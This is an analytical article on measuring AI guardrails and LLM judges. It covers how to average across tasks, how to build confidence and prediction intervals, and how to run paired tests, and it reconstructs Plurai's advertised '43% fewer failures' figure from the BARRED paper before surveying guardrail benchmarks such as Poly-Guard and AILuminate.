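The choice of tasks can matter more than the averaging rule. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guardrail to recognise the same problem in different formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a record of an AI agent at work. They report an average gain of 45.12 F1 points over its base model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, across three benchmarks: ATBench, which consists of agent records; PolicyGuardBench, which pairs such records with a policy; and DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' test of user-defined rules.

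| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | Gain | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 9.83 | 66.40 | 56.57 | 63% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.26 | 64.78 | 60.52 | 63% |
| DynaBench | 56.67 | 74.93 | 18.26 | 42% |

Each of the three gains differs from the average by more than 11 points, and their standard deviation is about 23 points. The relative reductions are more alike, so their average depends little on how it is calculated. The mean of the per-task reductions is 56%, the geometric mean of the ratios gives 57%, and the reduction in mean shortfall is 59%.

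Pham and colleagues chose the three benchmarks to test unfamiliar formats. They also tested the new model on eight sets of ordinary prompts and answers, which the starting model already handled well, and F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points. Averaged over all eleven test sets, the gain would be about 12 points instead of 45. Both figures are correct, but a company that checks only ordinary prompts should expect no improvement.

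The gain also depends on the weak starting scores. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7 on a balanced test set, so a model that starts at 4 or 10 could improve greatly just by flagging more. Compared with GPT-5.2, the new model has a larger shortfall, by 0.4% on ATBench, 93% on PolicyGuardBench and 9% on DynaBench.

#### Rankings on other benchmarks

Researchers have studied this instability more thoroughly on general AI benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) recalculated the average scores of about 55 models on different subsets of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. Many of the models were variants of similar designs, so their scores were probably close together. A ranking of guardrails that differ more in quality might be steadier.

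A task can also count twice by accident. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of a vision benchmark with 19 tasks, two of which are counting objects and estimating their distance in the same images. A guardrail benchmark with several datasets of similar jailbreaks would have the same problem.

One possible response is to ignore the scores and use only each system's rank on each task, so that no task dominates because its scores are more spread out. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain the drawback by comparing tasks to voters and models to candidates. Arrow's theorem, a famous result about elections, then applies. If there are at least three models and three tasks, and the tasks may rank the models in any order, no method based only on ranks can meet all of these conditions:

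- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task determines the overall ranking.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison.

Benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat their rivals violate the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, two of three models are tied for first place after nine tasks. A fourth model is then added, which loses to one leader on all nine tasks but beats the other on three. This breaks the tie, although neither leader's results have changed. A guardrail maker could exploit this by choosing which rivals to include.

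Counts of first-place rankings are also hard to interpret because the number of systems compared can differ between datasets. Goehausen and Sousa's detector ranks first on eight datasets, but one of those rankings includes 28 systems and another includes three.

Averaging scores avoids the problem of added rivals, but the resulting ranking is sensitive to changes within a task. If a tester replaces some of a task's labels with random ones, the order of the models on that task should stay the same, but the gaps between their scores shrink, so the task has less effect on the average. Zhang and Hardt looked for the changes of this kind that would disturb rankings the most. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, the overall rankings were more vulnerable when the order of the models varied more from task to task. They measured the worst case, so an accidental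 change would probably disturb a ranking less. But a benchmark with many different kinds of guardrail task will tend to have a less stable ranking than one whose tasks are nearly the same.

### The case for a single average

A company usually has to choose one guardrail, so it must weigh the tasks against each other. An explicit average at least makes the weights visible. Smith similarly argued that people will use single numbers anyway, so they should use good ones. Smith also thought a single number could predict performance very accurately if testers knew which programs a customer would run and how often.

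An average also limits selective reporting if the maker sets the tasks and weights before running the test. With 19 groups of results to choose from, almost any maker could find one where its product does well. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, has the highest score of all 35 guardrails on undisguised Russian requests.

The main argument against a single average is that it favours products that are fairly good at everything. Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M, a tiny detector for prompt attacks, has an overall score of 0.0006 in Oblakov and colleagues' ranking, because a geometric mean drops sharply if even one score is close to zero. A company that needs only that kind of detector would learn nothing from the overall score. Averages are most useful to a company whose own mix of tasks resembles the one in the test.

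### Spread between tasks and prediction intervals

A medical meta-analysis can report how much a treatment's effect varies between trials, as well as its average. For guardrails, the trials would be tasks, and the effect could be the logarithm of the failure ratio, on which halving and doubling are equal and opposite. The standard model is:

observed effect on a task = average effect + real difference for that task + sampling error

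Researchers estimate the standard deviation of the real differences, usually written *τ* (tau), by removing the variation that sampling error alone would produce. Removing it matters because small test sets often give extreme ratios. Two guardrails that each miss 5% of violations in the long run could easily miss three and seven in a sample of 100 violations, which would look like a 57% reduction.

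The model also suggests how much weight each task should have in the average:

weight = 1 / (*τ*² + the task's squared standard error)

The large test sets get most of the weight if the real differences between tasks are small, as they do when a tester pools the cases. If the differences are large, *τ*² is much larger than the sampling variances and the tasks count almost equally. These weights give a precise estimate of the average effect, but they don't account for a customer's traffic or the harm from each kind of mistake.

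A confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is. A buyer with a new task needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for the effect on one more task of the same general kind:

prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(*τ*² + the average's squared standard error)

The multiplier *t* is about 2 for a 95% interval when there are many tasks, and larger when there are few. Testing more tasks narrows the confidence interval towards zero width, but it cannot narrow the prediction interval below the width set by real differences between tasks.

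The 19 groups in Oblakov and colleagues' study show how different the two intervals can be. By the geometric mean of ratios, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's shortfall is 56% larger than Qwen3Guard's. A rough 95% confidence interval for this average runs from 2% to about 140% larger, so Qwen3Guard appears to be better on average. But the 95% prediction interval for a new group runs from 76% smaller to about ten times as large. A company with a new task therefore can't tell from the average which of the two would fail less often. (This calculation treats the groups as independent and all of the spread as real, and neither assumption is quite true.)

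With only a few tasks, the prediction interval can be too wide to be useful. Pham and colleagues' method cut the shortfall by at least 42% on all three benchmarks, yet the same rough calculation gives a prediction interval from a shortfall 88% smaller to one 55% larger. The interval is this wide because *t* is 4.3 for three tasks. With four tasks, as in *BARRED*, *t* would still be 3.2.

Prediction intervals also assume that the new task and the tested ones were drawn at random from the same population. Guardrail makers choose their own tasks and may prefer those that suit their product, which would make the interval too optimistic. A company whose rules are unlike any in the test would do better to label a few hundred of its own cases and run both systems on them.

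## The claim of 43% fewer failures than a GPT judge, recalculated

Plurai launched on Product Hunt on 29 April 2026, advertising "over 43% fewer failures" and citing BARRED as the research behind its product. In the launch post, its chief executive, Ilan Kadar, said the comparison was with GPT-5 as the judge. When a user asked whether the 43% was an average over any type of task, the company replied that it came from research benchmarks "across multiple tasks" and referred the user to the paper for the full breakdown.

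That answer doesn't specify which trained model achieved the 43% or how Plurai combined the tasks. But the paper gives each model's accuracy on each test set, so anyone can look for a comparison that produces the advertised figure. In total across all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano makes 43.5% fewer errors after training with BARRED than GPT-5-mini does, which is close to that figure. This is a reconstruction from rounded accuracies, and Plurai may have calculated its figure differently.

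### How BARRED trains a guardrail

BARRED starts from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples (20 for one task, 30 for another). GPT-5-mini lists ways that cases under the policy could differ. For a policy against disclosing employees' locations, one variation is coordinates that belong to a landmark rather than a person. GPT-5-mini then writes a borderline case for a given variation, along with its intended label.

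An advocate for that label then debates two judges, as described earlier. One judge is told to favour recall and the other to be strict. If they don't both accept the label within two rounds, GPT-5-mini rewrites the case based on their objections. In one example, the case was supposed to comply with the privacy policy, but its chatbot gave out the coordinates of three named technicians, which both judges called a violation. In the rewritten case, the chatbot refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead.

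The last step is to fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on 1,000 of these cases. Mazza and Levi fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano and four sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Mazza and Levi also tried replacing the debate with a single model that criticised and revised its own cases. A guardrail trained on the results was right on 53% of human-annotated cases, compared with 58% when the training cases were not checked. They attribute this to a model's tendency to reinforce its first judgment when it has no opponent.

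Users on Product Hunt asked how Plurai stops the debaters from sharing the same biases, since validation by consensus can inherit the judge's failings. Plurai replied that the debate is deliberately asymmetric, with an advocate who must persuade independent judges. Different roles may well expose careless labeling, but all the debaters are copies of GPT-5-mini, so they could still agree on a mistake that GPT-5-mini makes consistently.

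### Four tasks and eight test sets

The paper tests four policies. Two are the customer-service rules on repeated messages and employees' locations, both adapted from DynaGuard's benchmark. The third requires an AI agent's plan for a research task to use only the listed tools, avoid spelling out individual tool calls, and end with a set tag. The fourth calls for detecting health advice in a text.

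Each task has a human-curated test set and a synthetic one, for a total of eight sets and 1,112 cases. Mazza and Levi built the human-curated sets in different ways. For the plans, they first added the end tag that the originals all lacked. They kept 82 of the repaired plans as acceptable cases, and a human annotator created 82 violations by introducing a distinct fault into each. For health advice, they drew 200 test cases from an existing benchmark of 5,656 texts.

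The synthetic cases may favour the trained models, which learned from similar cases. In the experiment on checking methods, the full method reached 99% accuracy on synthetic cases but 85% on human-annotated ones, so its error rate was about 15 times as high on the human-annotated cases. Human checks on the labels don't remove this advantage, because even a correctly labelled synthetic case can be easier for a model trained on many similar ones.

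Mazza and Levi tested five general models as LLM judges: GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and the untrained Qwen2.5-14B. They also tested two ready-made guardrails, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and Glider. They did not test GPT-5, the model named in the advertisement.

Kadar nevertheless repeats the claim about GPT-5 in *Where SLMs beat GPT-5*, which cites the paper and says that small language models "outperform GPT-5 on boundary decisions". AIToolly, a third-party directory of AI products, gives the same 43% as a comparison with GPT-5.2, which the paper didn't test either. Plurai could have unpublished results for these models. If not, the advertised judge is a larger model than the one Plurai beat. If the larger model made 20% fewer errors than GPT-5-mini, the reduction would fall from 43.5% to 29%.

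By contrast, *Fence* (2026), which also trains small guardrails on synthetic data, gives the exact version of its reference judge, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. A different language model wrote the judge's prompts, to remove any bias from handwritten prompts. This stops the researchers from deliberately handicapping the judge, but the judge's performance still depends on the quality of its prompts.

*BARRED* gave every model the same classification prompt, which is fair in that the judges did not get worse instructions. But the fine-tuned models were trained with that prompt on 1,000 synthetic cases, and the judges were not. Using the same cases to improve a judge's prompt would make the judge a stronger baseline.

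### Adding up the errors

An accuracy can be converted to an approximate number of errors by multiplying one minus the accuracy by the number of cases. Over the eight sets, GPT-5-mini makes about 121 errors and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano about 68. The error rate falls from 10.9% to 6.1%, an absolute reduction of 4.8 percentage points. (The reduction is 43.5% before the two totals are rounded to whole errors.)

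Rounding makes this figure approximate. If the paper rounds accuracies to the nearest percentage point, each could be off by up to half a point, or one error in a set of 200. These differences mostly cancel out over eight sets, but the true reduction could easily be a point or two higher or lower. The close match with "over 43%" is good evidence, though not proof, that Plurai pooled the errors this way.

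The match also suggests that Plurai's advertisement names the wrong kind of model. Plurai attributes the 43% to "small language models", but Mazza and Levi class GPT-4.1-nano as a large language model and use Qwen2.5 as their small one. The distinction matters because Plurai offers to install its guardrails on a customer's own premises, which would normally require a model with downloadable weights, such as Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1-nano's weights can't be downloaded, and Mazza and Levi trained it through Microsoft's Azure service.

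The next table compares several of the trained models with several judges. The error counts are approximate. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each change, explained below.

| Trained model | Compared with | Errors, trained model and judge | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-mini | 68 and 121 | 43.5% fewer | 25% to 57% fewer |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1 | 68 and 170 | 60% fewer | 48% to 69% fewer |
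| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano before training | 68 and 360 | 81% fewer | 76% to 85% fewer |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5-mini | 90 and 121 | 26% fewer | 4% to 43% fewer |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-5-mini | 135 and 121 | 12% more | 11% fewer to 41% more |

The first three rows describe the same guardrail and the same answers, so Plurai could have advertised 60% or 81% by naming a weaker judge. By that standard 43% was a restrained choice, but it came from Plurai's best trained model. A customer who installs the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has more reason to expect a 26% reduction in errors than a 43% reduction, and one who installs the 3-billion-parameter model has no good reason to expect any improvement over GPT-5-mini.

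### Where the 53 avoided errors come from

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano makes 53 fewer errors than GPT-5-mini. About 32 of the 53 (60%) come from the human-curated health set, which has only 18% of the test cases. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is about 16 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's on those 200 cases, but only about 2.3 points higher on the other 912.

The meaning of "health advice" may explain part of this gap. In one of the paper's sample debates, a user asks how a vaccine ingredient works and the chatbot explains it. One judge first labels this health advice because it reads borderline cases leniently, then changes its label after the other judge and the advocate argue that advice has to recommend something. If GPT-5-mini makes the same mistake when it judges alone, training on the debated labels would teach a guardrail the narrower meaning. Adding a sentence with that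 definition to GPT-5-mini's prompt might do the same. If that sentence removed half of the 32 errors, the overall reduction would fall from 43.5% to 35%.

The reduction ranges from 0% to 83% across the eight test sets. The mean of the eight reductions is 36%, lower than the pooled figure because pooling gives more weight to the sets where the judge makes many errors. The mean is 26% for the four human-curated sets, which implies about 46% for the four synthetic ones. The 26% is probably the most relevant of these figures for a company that wants to check real conversations, although it also averages very different results.

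Recalculated reductions are least reliable when accuracies are close to 100%, because rounding then has a large effect on the error rate. A published accuracy of 99% could mean an error rate of 0.5% or of nearly 1.5%. Two systems that both round to 99% could therefore have error rates that differ by almost a factor of three, yet a recalculation from the rounded figures would show a reduction of 0%.

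### Sampling error

Even exact counts would leave some doubt, because the 1,112 cases are only a sample of those that could have been in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary collection. The aim is to estimate how well a model would do on the whole collection. The standard error measures how much such an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it is:

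standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For GPT-5-mini, *p* is 10.9% and *n* is 1,112, so the standard error is about 0.93 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a range of 9.1% to 12.7%. For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, the interval is 4.7% to 7.5%. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

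A relative reduction depends on the ratio of two error rates, so its uncertainty combines the uncertainty of both. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the two systems' samples are treated as independent, its standard error is:

√(1/68 − 1/1,112 + 1/121 − 1/1,112) = 0.146

The trained model's error rate is 0.565 times GPT-5-mini's, and the logarithm of 0.565 is −0.571. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.146 gives a range from −0.856 to −0.286, or ratios between about 0.42 and 0.75. This is good evidence that the trained model makes fewer errors, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%.

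Individual test sets are much less informative. On the human-curated repetition set, the trained model makes about 6 errors and GPT-5-mini about 9. That is a 33% reduction, but the same calculation gives an interval from about 75% fewer errors to more than 80% more, so this set shows no clear difference between the two models.

#### Small test sets

The standard formula for a confidence interval becomes unreliable when errors are rare. If a guardrail makes one error in 100 cases, the formula puts its true error rate between −1% and 3%, but an error rate can't be negative. If the guardrail makes no errors, the interval has zero width, which would imply that it is certain never to fail.

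*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured this problem by simulating tests of models whose true accuracy was known. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes. For one error in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

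Bowyer and colleagues also object to treating different tasks as one large sample, because cases from two tasks don't come from the same distribution. This objection applies to the pooled interval of 25% to 57%, which describes what might happen with new cases from the same eight sources in the same proportions. The interval doesn't cover a customer's own policy, about which four tasks give very little information.

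#### Related cases

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but the 164 human-curated plans come in pairs of an acceptable plan and the same plan with a fault added. A model that misunderstands the underlying task may get both wrong. The synthetic sets could have a similar problem if they contain several cases built on the same variation of a policy.

Researchers call such groups clusters and can correct for them by adding a term for how strongly the scores within each cluster vary together. If the scores in a cluster always match, the whole cluster counts as one observation. Miller calculated this correction for real results from Anthropic models on three benchmarks. It raised the standard error by 10% on one reading test and by 88% on a set of maths problems translated into several languages. It tripled the standard error on another reading test, which had many questions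 about each passage.

An 88% increase would widen the interval for Plurai's 43.5% to between 3% and 67%. The effect on *BARRED* is probably smaller, because its known clusters are pairs, whereas the maths problems came in groups of ten. Still, uncorrected errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It corrects for this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each one together. For the plans, this would mean resampling the 82 pairs.

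### Why a paired test needs each verdict

The trained model and GPT-5-mini judged the same cases, so treating their samples as independent discards information. A difficult case that both got wrong doesn't help show which is better. A paired analysis looks at the differences case by case. Miller recommends it wherever possible because two models usually have trouble with some of the same questions, and pairing then gives a narrower interval without more data. In one of his examples, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

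For right-or-wrong verdicts, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the cases on which exactly one system is wrong. If the two systems are equally good, each should be the one at fault about half the time, like heads and tails. With *b* for the cases that only the judge gets wrong and *c* for those that only the guardrail gets wrong, the test statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

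Values above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. Published accuracies give *b* − *c*, the difference between the two error totals, but not *b* + *c*. Error totals of 68 and 121 could come from either of these two patterns or anything between them.

| | All of the guardrail's errors are also the judge's | No error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 68 | 0 |
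| Only the judge wrong | 53 | 121 |
| Only the guardrail wrong | 0 | 68 |
| Both right | 991 | 923 |
| **McNemar's statistic** | 53 | 14.9 |
| **95% interval for the reduction** | 34% to 52% | 24% to 58% |

The pooled gap is unlikely to be due to chance, whatever the missing verdicts are. If the cases are independent, two equally good systems would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 tests, even if they never made the same mistake. The verdicts are needed only to estimate how precise the 43.5% is.

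On the repetition set, the guardrail's 6 errors against the judge's 9 cannot establish a difference, however the errors overlap. The evidence for the guardrail would be strongest if the judge also made all 6 of its errors, leaving 3 cases that only the judge got wrong. Even then, if the two were equally accurate, all 3 disagreements would favor the same side a quarter of the time by chance.

The verdicts matter most for results in between. Suppose a judge makes 30 errors and a guardrail makes 20. If they have no errors in common, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. If all 20 of the guardrail's errors are among the judge's 30, that falls to 0.2%. Readers can't tell from the two accuracies alone whether such a result is weak or strong evidence.

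Case-level verdicts would also help account for the number of comparisons. *BARRED* has five trained models and five LLM judges, which makes 25 pairs. The best trained model on any test set probably owes some of its lead to luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that compares all the models at once on the same questions. With only two models, it gives the same result as an ordinary paired test.

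### Claims that the paper supports

The best-supported result in *BARRED* is that its training greatly improves a weak model. GPT-4.1-nano makes about 360 errors before training and 68 after, and this comparison doesn't depend on which other model was chosen as a rival. The result is useful to a company that has a written policy but no labelled data. The experiment on checking methods is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from vetting the synthetic cases, not just producing them.

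The paper also supports a narrower version of the advertised claim. On 1,112 cases from four tasks, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano had an error rate of 6.1%, about 44% lower than GPT-5-mini's 10.9%. These errors include both misses and false alarms, so a customer with few real violations would need separate rates for each to know whether the guardrail makes fewer errors on ordinary traffic.

The evidence for the smallest models is weaker than Mazza and Levi suggest. They conclude that models with 3 billion parameters consistently outperform or match leading LLMs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model does make about a fifth fewer errors than GPT-4.1 when the test sets are pooled, but it does worse than GPT-5-mini on six of the eight sets. Its total result against GPT-5-mini could still be called a match, because the interval includes no difference, but the model doesn't match GPT-5-mini consistently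 across the test sets. A Product Hunt comment during the launch, apparently from Plurai, made the stronger claim that a 3-billion-parameter model "beats LLM-as-judge on edge cases".

Plurai also says its work with early partners cut "failures reaching users" by 82%, according to Jewish News' *The Israeli founders giving AI agents a test drive*. That work included simulating thousands of users, finding faults in the partners' AI agents and helping developers fix them, as well as training small models. Fixing an agent's faults reduces the number of failures that reach users even if the guardrail is no better at catching mistakes. The gap between 43% and 82% is therefore not evidence that Plurai's guardrails have improved.

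## Benchmarks and reporting standards for guardrails and judges

Plurai chose the policies, test cases and judges for its comparison, as guardrail makers usually do. With a shared benchmark, an outsider makes those choices once for everyone. Buyers can then compare the products' failure rates directly, without needing a reference judge.

Guardrail models have no common standard for evaluation, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA. Of the larger benchmarks, GuardBench and Poly-Guard score each guardrail separately, and AILuminate compares whole chatbots with reference chatbots. None of the three reports how much a guardrail reduces failures relative to one common LLM judge, though Poly-Guard publishes enough data to calculate it.

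### Benchmarks for guardrails

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented GuardBench in 2024 and later added a public leaderboard. Kang and colleagues' Poly-Guard tested 19 guardrails on cases from eight domains, including finance, law and education. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten detectors on prompt injections hidden in emails and tables.

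| Test | Size | Source of labels | Share of violations | Score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | 40 datasets | Each dataset's own labels | Varies | Average over datasets | 86% (Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, in 2025) |
| Poly-Guard | Over 100,000 cases | The kind of example requested from the model that wrote it | About half | F1, recall and false alarm rate | F1 of 64% to 90%, depending on the domain |
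| Mozilla.ai, emails | 22,498 cases | Attacks and harmless prompts from separate datasets | 50% | F1 | 0.87 (Sentinel) |
| Mozilla.ai, tables | 33,798 cases | The same | 67% | F1 | 0.91 (PIGuard) |

GuardBench is the broadest of these and covers five languages, so it suits a buyer who wants a general ranking on familiar harms. The figures come from IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, and IBM makes the Granite Guardian models that took six of the top ten places. The best model from another company scored 82%. If the shortfall from 100% is counted as failure, IBM's best model has about 22% fewer failures than that model, but rounding alone could put the reduction between 17% and 27%. Only five of the 40 datasets were new, so guardrail makers could have used many of the others during development.

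Poly-Guard is more useful to a buyer in a particular industry. Its main results cover 12 domains or parts of domains, and four different guardrails have the highest F1 in at least one of them. A newer version isn't always better. On cases based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 has an F1 of 64.4% and Llama Guard 4 has 6.0%, although Llama Guard 4 is better on social media.

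Other benchmarks test narrower abilities. SafePyramid and DynaGuard's benchmark use written policies, and ATBench uses records of AI agents at work. GuardZoo and the 35-model comparison behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro combine many older datasets. Each allows a fair comparison between guardrails run on it in the same way, but scores from different benchmarks can't be compared with each other.

### Reductions calculated from Poly-Guard

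One of the 19 products that Kang and colleagues tested is LLM Guard running on GPT-4o, which is in effect an LLM judge. It can therefore serve as a common reference for the other 18. The published recall gives the miss rate, and F1 and recall together also give the total number of errors. F1 equals twice the violations caught, divided by that same number plus all errors, so:

errors per violation in the test set = 2 × recall × (1/F1 − 1)

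The table applies this to IBM's Granite Guardian 3B. The last column is approximate because some published scores may be averages across several companies or platforms.

| Domain | LLM Guard's miss rate | Granite Guardian's miss rate | Change in misses | Change in all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources (service companies) | 39.3% | 10.9% | 72% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Education | 48.3% | 15.6% | 68% fewer | 31% fewer |
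| Finance | 24.4% | 14.0% | 43% fewer | 26% fewer |
| Law | 44.3% | 25.7% | 42% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Messaging | 21.9% | 18.4% | 16% fewer | 41% more |
| Cybersecurity | 9.8% | 10.0% | 2% more | 8% fewer |

Every row compares the same guardrail with the same judge on the same benchmark, yet the change in missed violations ranges from 2% more to 72% fewer. IBM could truthfully advertise 43% fewer missed violations than a GPT-4o judge by citing only the finance result, or 72% fewer by citing only the human resources result.

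The 72% reduction in misses also comes with many more false alarms. For every 100 violations in the human resources cases, LLM Guard misses 39 and raises about 10 false alarms, while Granite Guardian misses 11 and raises about 33. Granite Guardian misses fewer because it flags more. In messaging, its extra false alarms outweigh the misses it avoids. A benchmark that ranked guardrails by their reduction in misses against a common judge would favour those that flag more, unless it also fixed the false alarm rate.

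GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, and a stronger judge would probably shrink most of these reductions. The guardrails would still rank in the same order within each domain, because each one's miss rate would be divided by the same new figure.

### Side-by-side tests by outsiders

Mozilla.ai tested ten detectors made by other developers, using any-guardrail, a free tool it maintains for running different guardrails through one interface. The attacks came from BIPIA, a public collection of prompt injections. BIPIA contains no harmless cases, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix and used the same ones for the emails and the tables.

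The published precision and recall are enough to work out approximate miss rates and false alarm rates.

| Detector | Misses on emails | Misses on tables | False alarms | F1 on emails | F1 on tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | Under 1% | Under 1% | 56% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| PIGuard | 4% | 6% | 26% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sentinel | 18% | 98% | 6% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Harm Guard | 54% | 91% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.17 |

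Deepset caught nearly every attack in both tests and wrongly flagged the same harmless prompts, yet its shortfall from a perfect F1 score is about 40% smaller on the table test. This is because the table test has twice as many attacks for the same number of harmless prompts. PIGuard's F1 is also higher on the table test, even though it misses 50% more attacks there.

Sentinel has the best F1 on emails, where it makes nearly a fifth fewer errors than PIGuard, but it makes more than five times as many errors as PIGuard on tables. A company that chose Sentinel based on the email results would have almost no protection against instructions hidden in a spreadsheet.

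Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard is strong against these attacks and permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. Its 26% false alarm rate on WildGuardMix seems too high for most products, but the rate in those products may be different, because some of the harmless prompts in this safety dataset deliberately resemble harmful ones. The prompts are also chatbot requests rather than emails or tables, so the test doesn't measure how often PIGuard would flag an ordinary invoice.

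Mozilla.ai also tested whether two customisable judges, FlowJudge and Glider, could tell if an AI agent had called the right software function. Neither was built for this task, and neither did well. When its prompt included examples, FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.50 in each of three identical runs. But Cohen's kappa between any two runs was only 0.26 or 0.27, so the judge often gave different verdicts on the same cases, an inconsistency that the F1 scores alone do not show.

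Artificial Analysis tested general safety guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Its partner NVIDIA has an interest in the result because NVIDIA's own models were among those tested, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It published every prompt it wrote. For models that need a policy, it wrote one broad policy and used it for all three datasets.

The headline score is the mean of the three F1 scores. XSTest, a set of 450 handmade prompts that test whether a model refuses harmless requests, therefore counts as much as ToxicChat, which has 5,083 prompts from real users. Each XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt. The share of prompts that are violations also differs, at about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest.

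The comparison includes two general models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, run with a short classifier prompt. These come close to a common reference judge because anyone can download the models and reuse the prompt. Artificial Analysis calls them exploratory baselines and does not report the guardrails' results as failure reductions relative to them.

### Benchmarks for LLM judges

The best-known benchmarks for judges mostly test how well a judge compares answers, but a guardrail usually has to decide whether to block a single text. JudgeBench gives a judge two answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, and tests whether it picks the better one. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a judge can pick the one good answer among four.

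A judge's score on such comparisons doesn't give its error rate as a guardrail. Suppose a judge rates how harmful each answer is, from 0 to 1, on two invented pairs:

| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question about medicines | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Question about locks | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The judge ranks both pairs correctly, so its score is 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block both answers about medicines and pass both answers about locks, getting half of them wrong. No other threshold gets all four right, because any threshold low enough to block the harmful answer about locks also blocks the harmless one about medicines. The preferences may also concern correctness or helpfulness, which a company's policy might not mention.

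Tests of factual grounding are closer to a guardrail's job. In LLM-AggreFact, a model makes a yes-or-no decision about whether a document supports a single claim. Models are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of supported and unsupported claims that they classify correctly. This score doesn't depend on the violation share, but it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. IBM reports that Granite Guardian was among the top three on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in October 2025.

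Some newer tests of judges measure performance at a threshold that would be usable in practice. Abnormal AI's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* compares 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. Most were decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The company sells email security and removes any email that its system calls an attack, so it can tolerate very few false alarms. It first ranked the models by a composite score, then by how many attacks each caught at 99% precision. Most of the models, including all 34 open ones that it ran itself, caught only a small fraction of attacks at that precision.

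But precision depends on the share of violations in the data, and attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary mail than in this test. A model set to 99% precision on this test could fall well short of that in use.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate is the closest thing to a public scale for relative failure rates. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses it to grade chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard. In the official test, a chatbot answers 12,000 private prompts in one language. A group of language models then classifies each answer as violating AILuminate's standard or not. MLCommons divides the chatbot's rate of violating answers by that of a reference system.

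| Grade | Violating answers | As a relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most about 0.1% of answers | Doesn't depend on the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference's rate | More than 50% fewer |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | From 50% fewer to 50% more |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | More than 50% more |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 200% more |

MLCommons has kept these boundaries since the first version. On this scale, a chatbot with 43% fewer violating answers than the reference and one with 43% more would both get a grade of Good.

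MLCommons builds the reference from the two chatbots that do best on the benchmark among models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference rate, both overall and for each hazard, is the higher of the two chatbots' rates. This guarantees that at least two small open models earn a Good or better, and it prevents a maker from choosing a weak competitor as the reference.

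A fixed reference, like a common judge, allows the ratios for different chatbots to be compared directly. The grades alone are less informative, because a Very Good chatbot with a ratio of 0.49 is almost the same as a Good one with 0.51, while the ratios of two Good chatbots could differ by a factor of three.

#### When the reference changes

MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, which raises the standard. A chatbot with 0.8% violating answers is graded Very Good against a reference with 2%, because the ratio is 0.4. If a later reference has 1%, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the same chatbot drops to Good, although its answers haven't changed.

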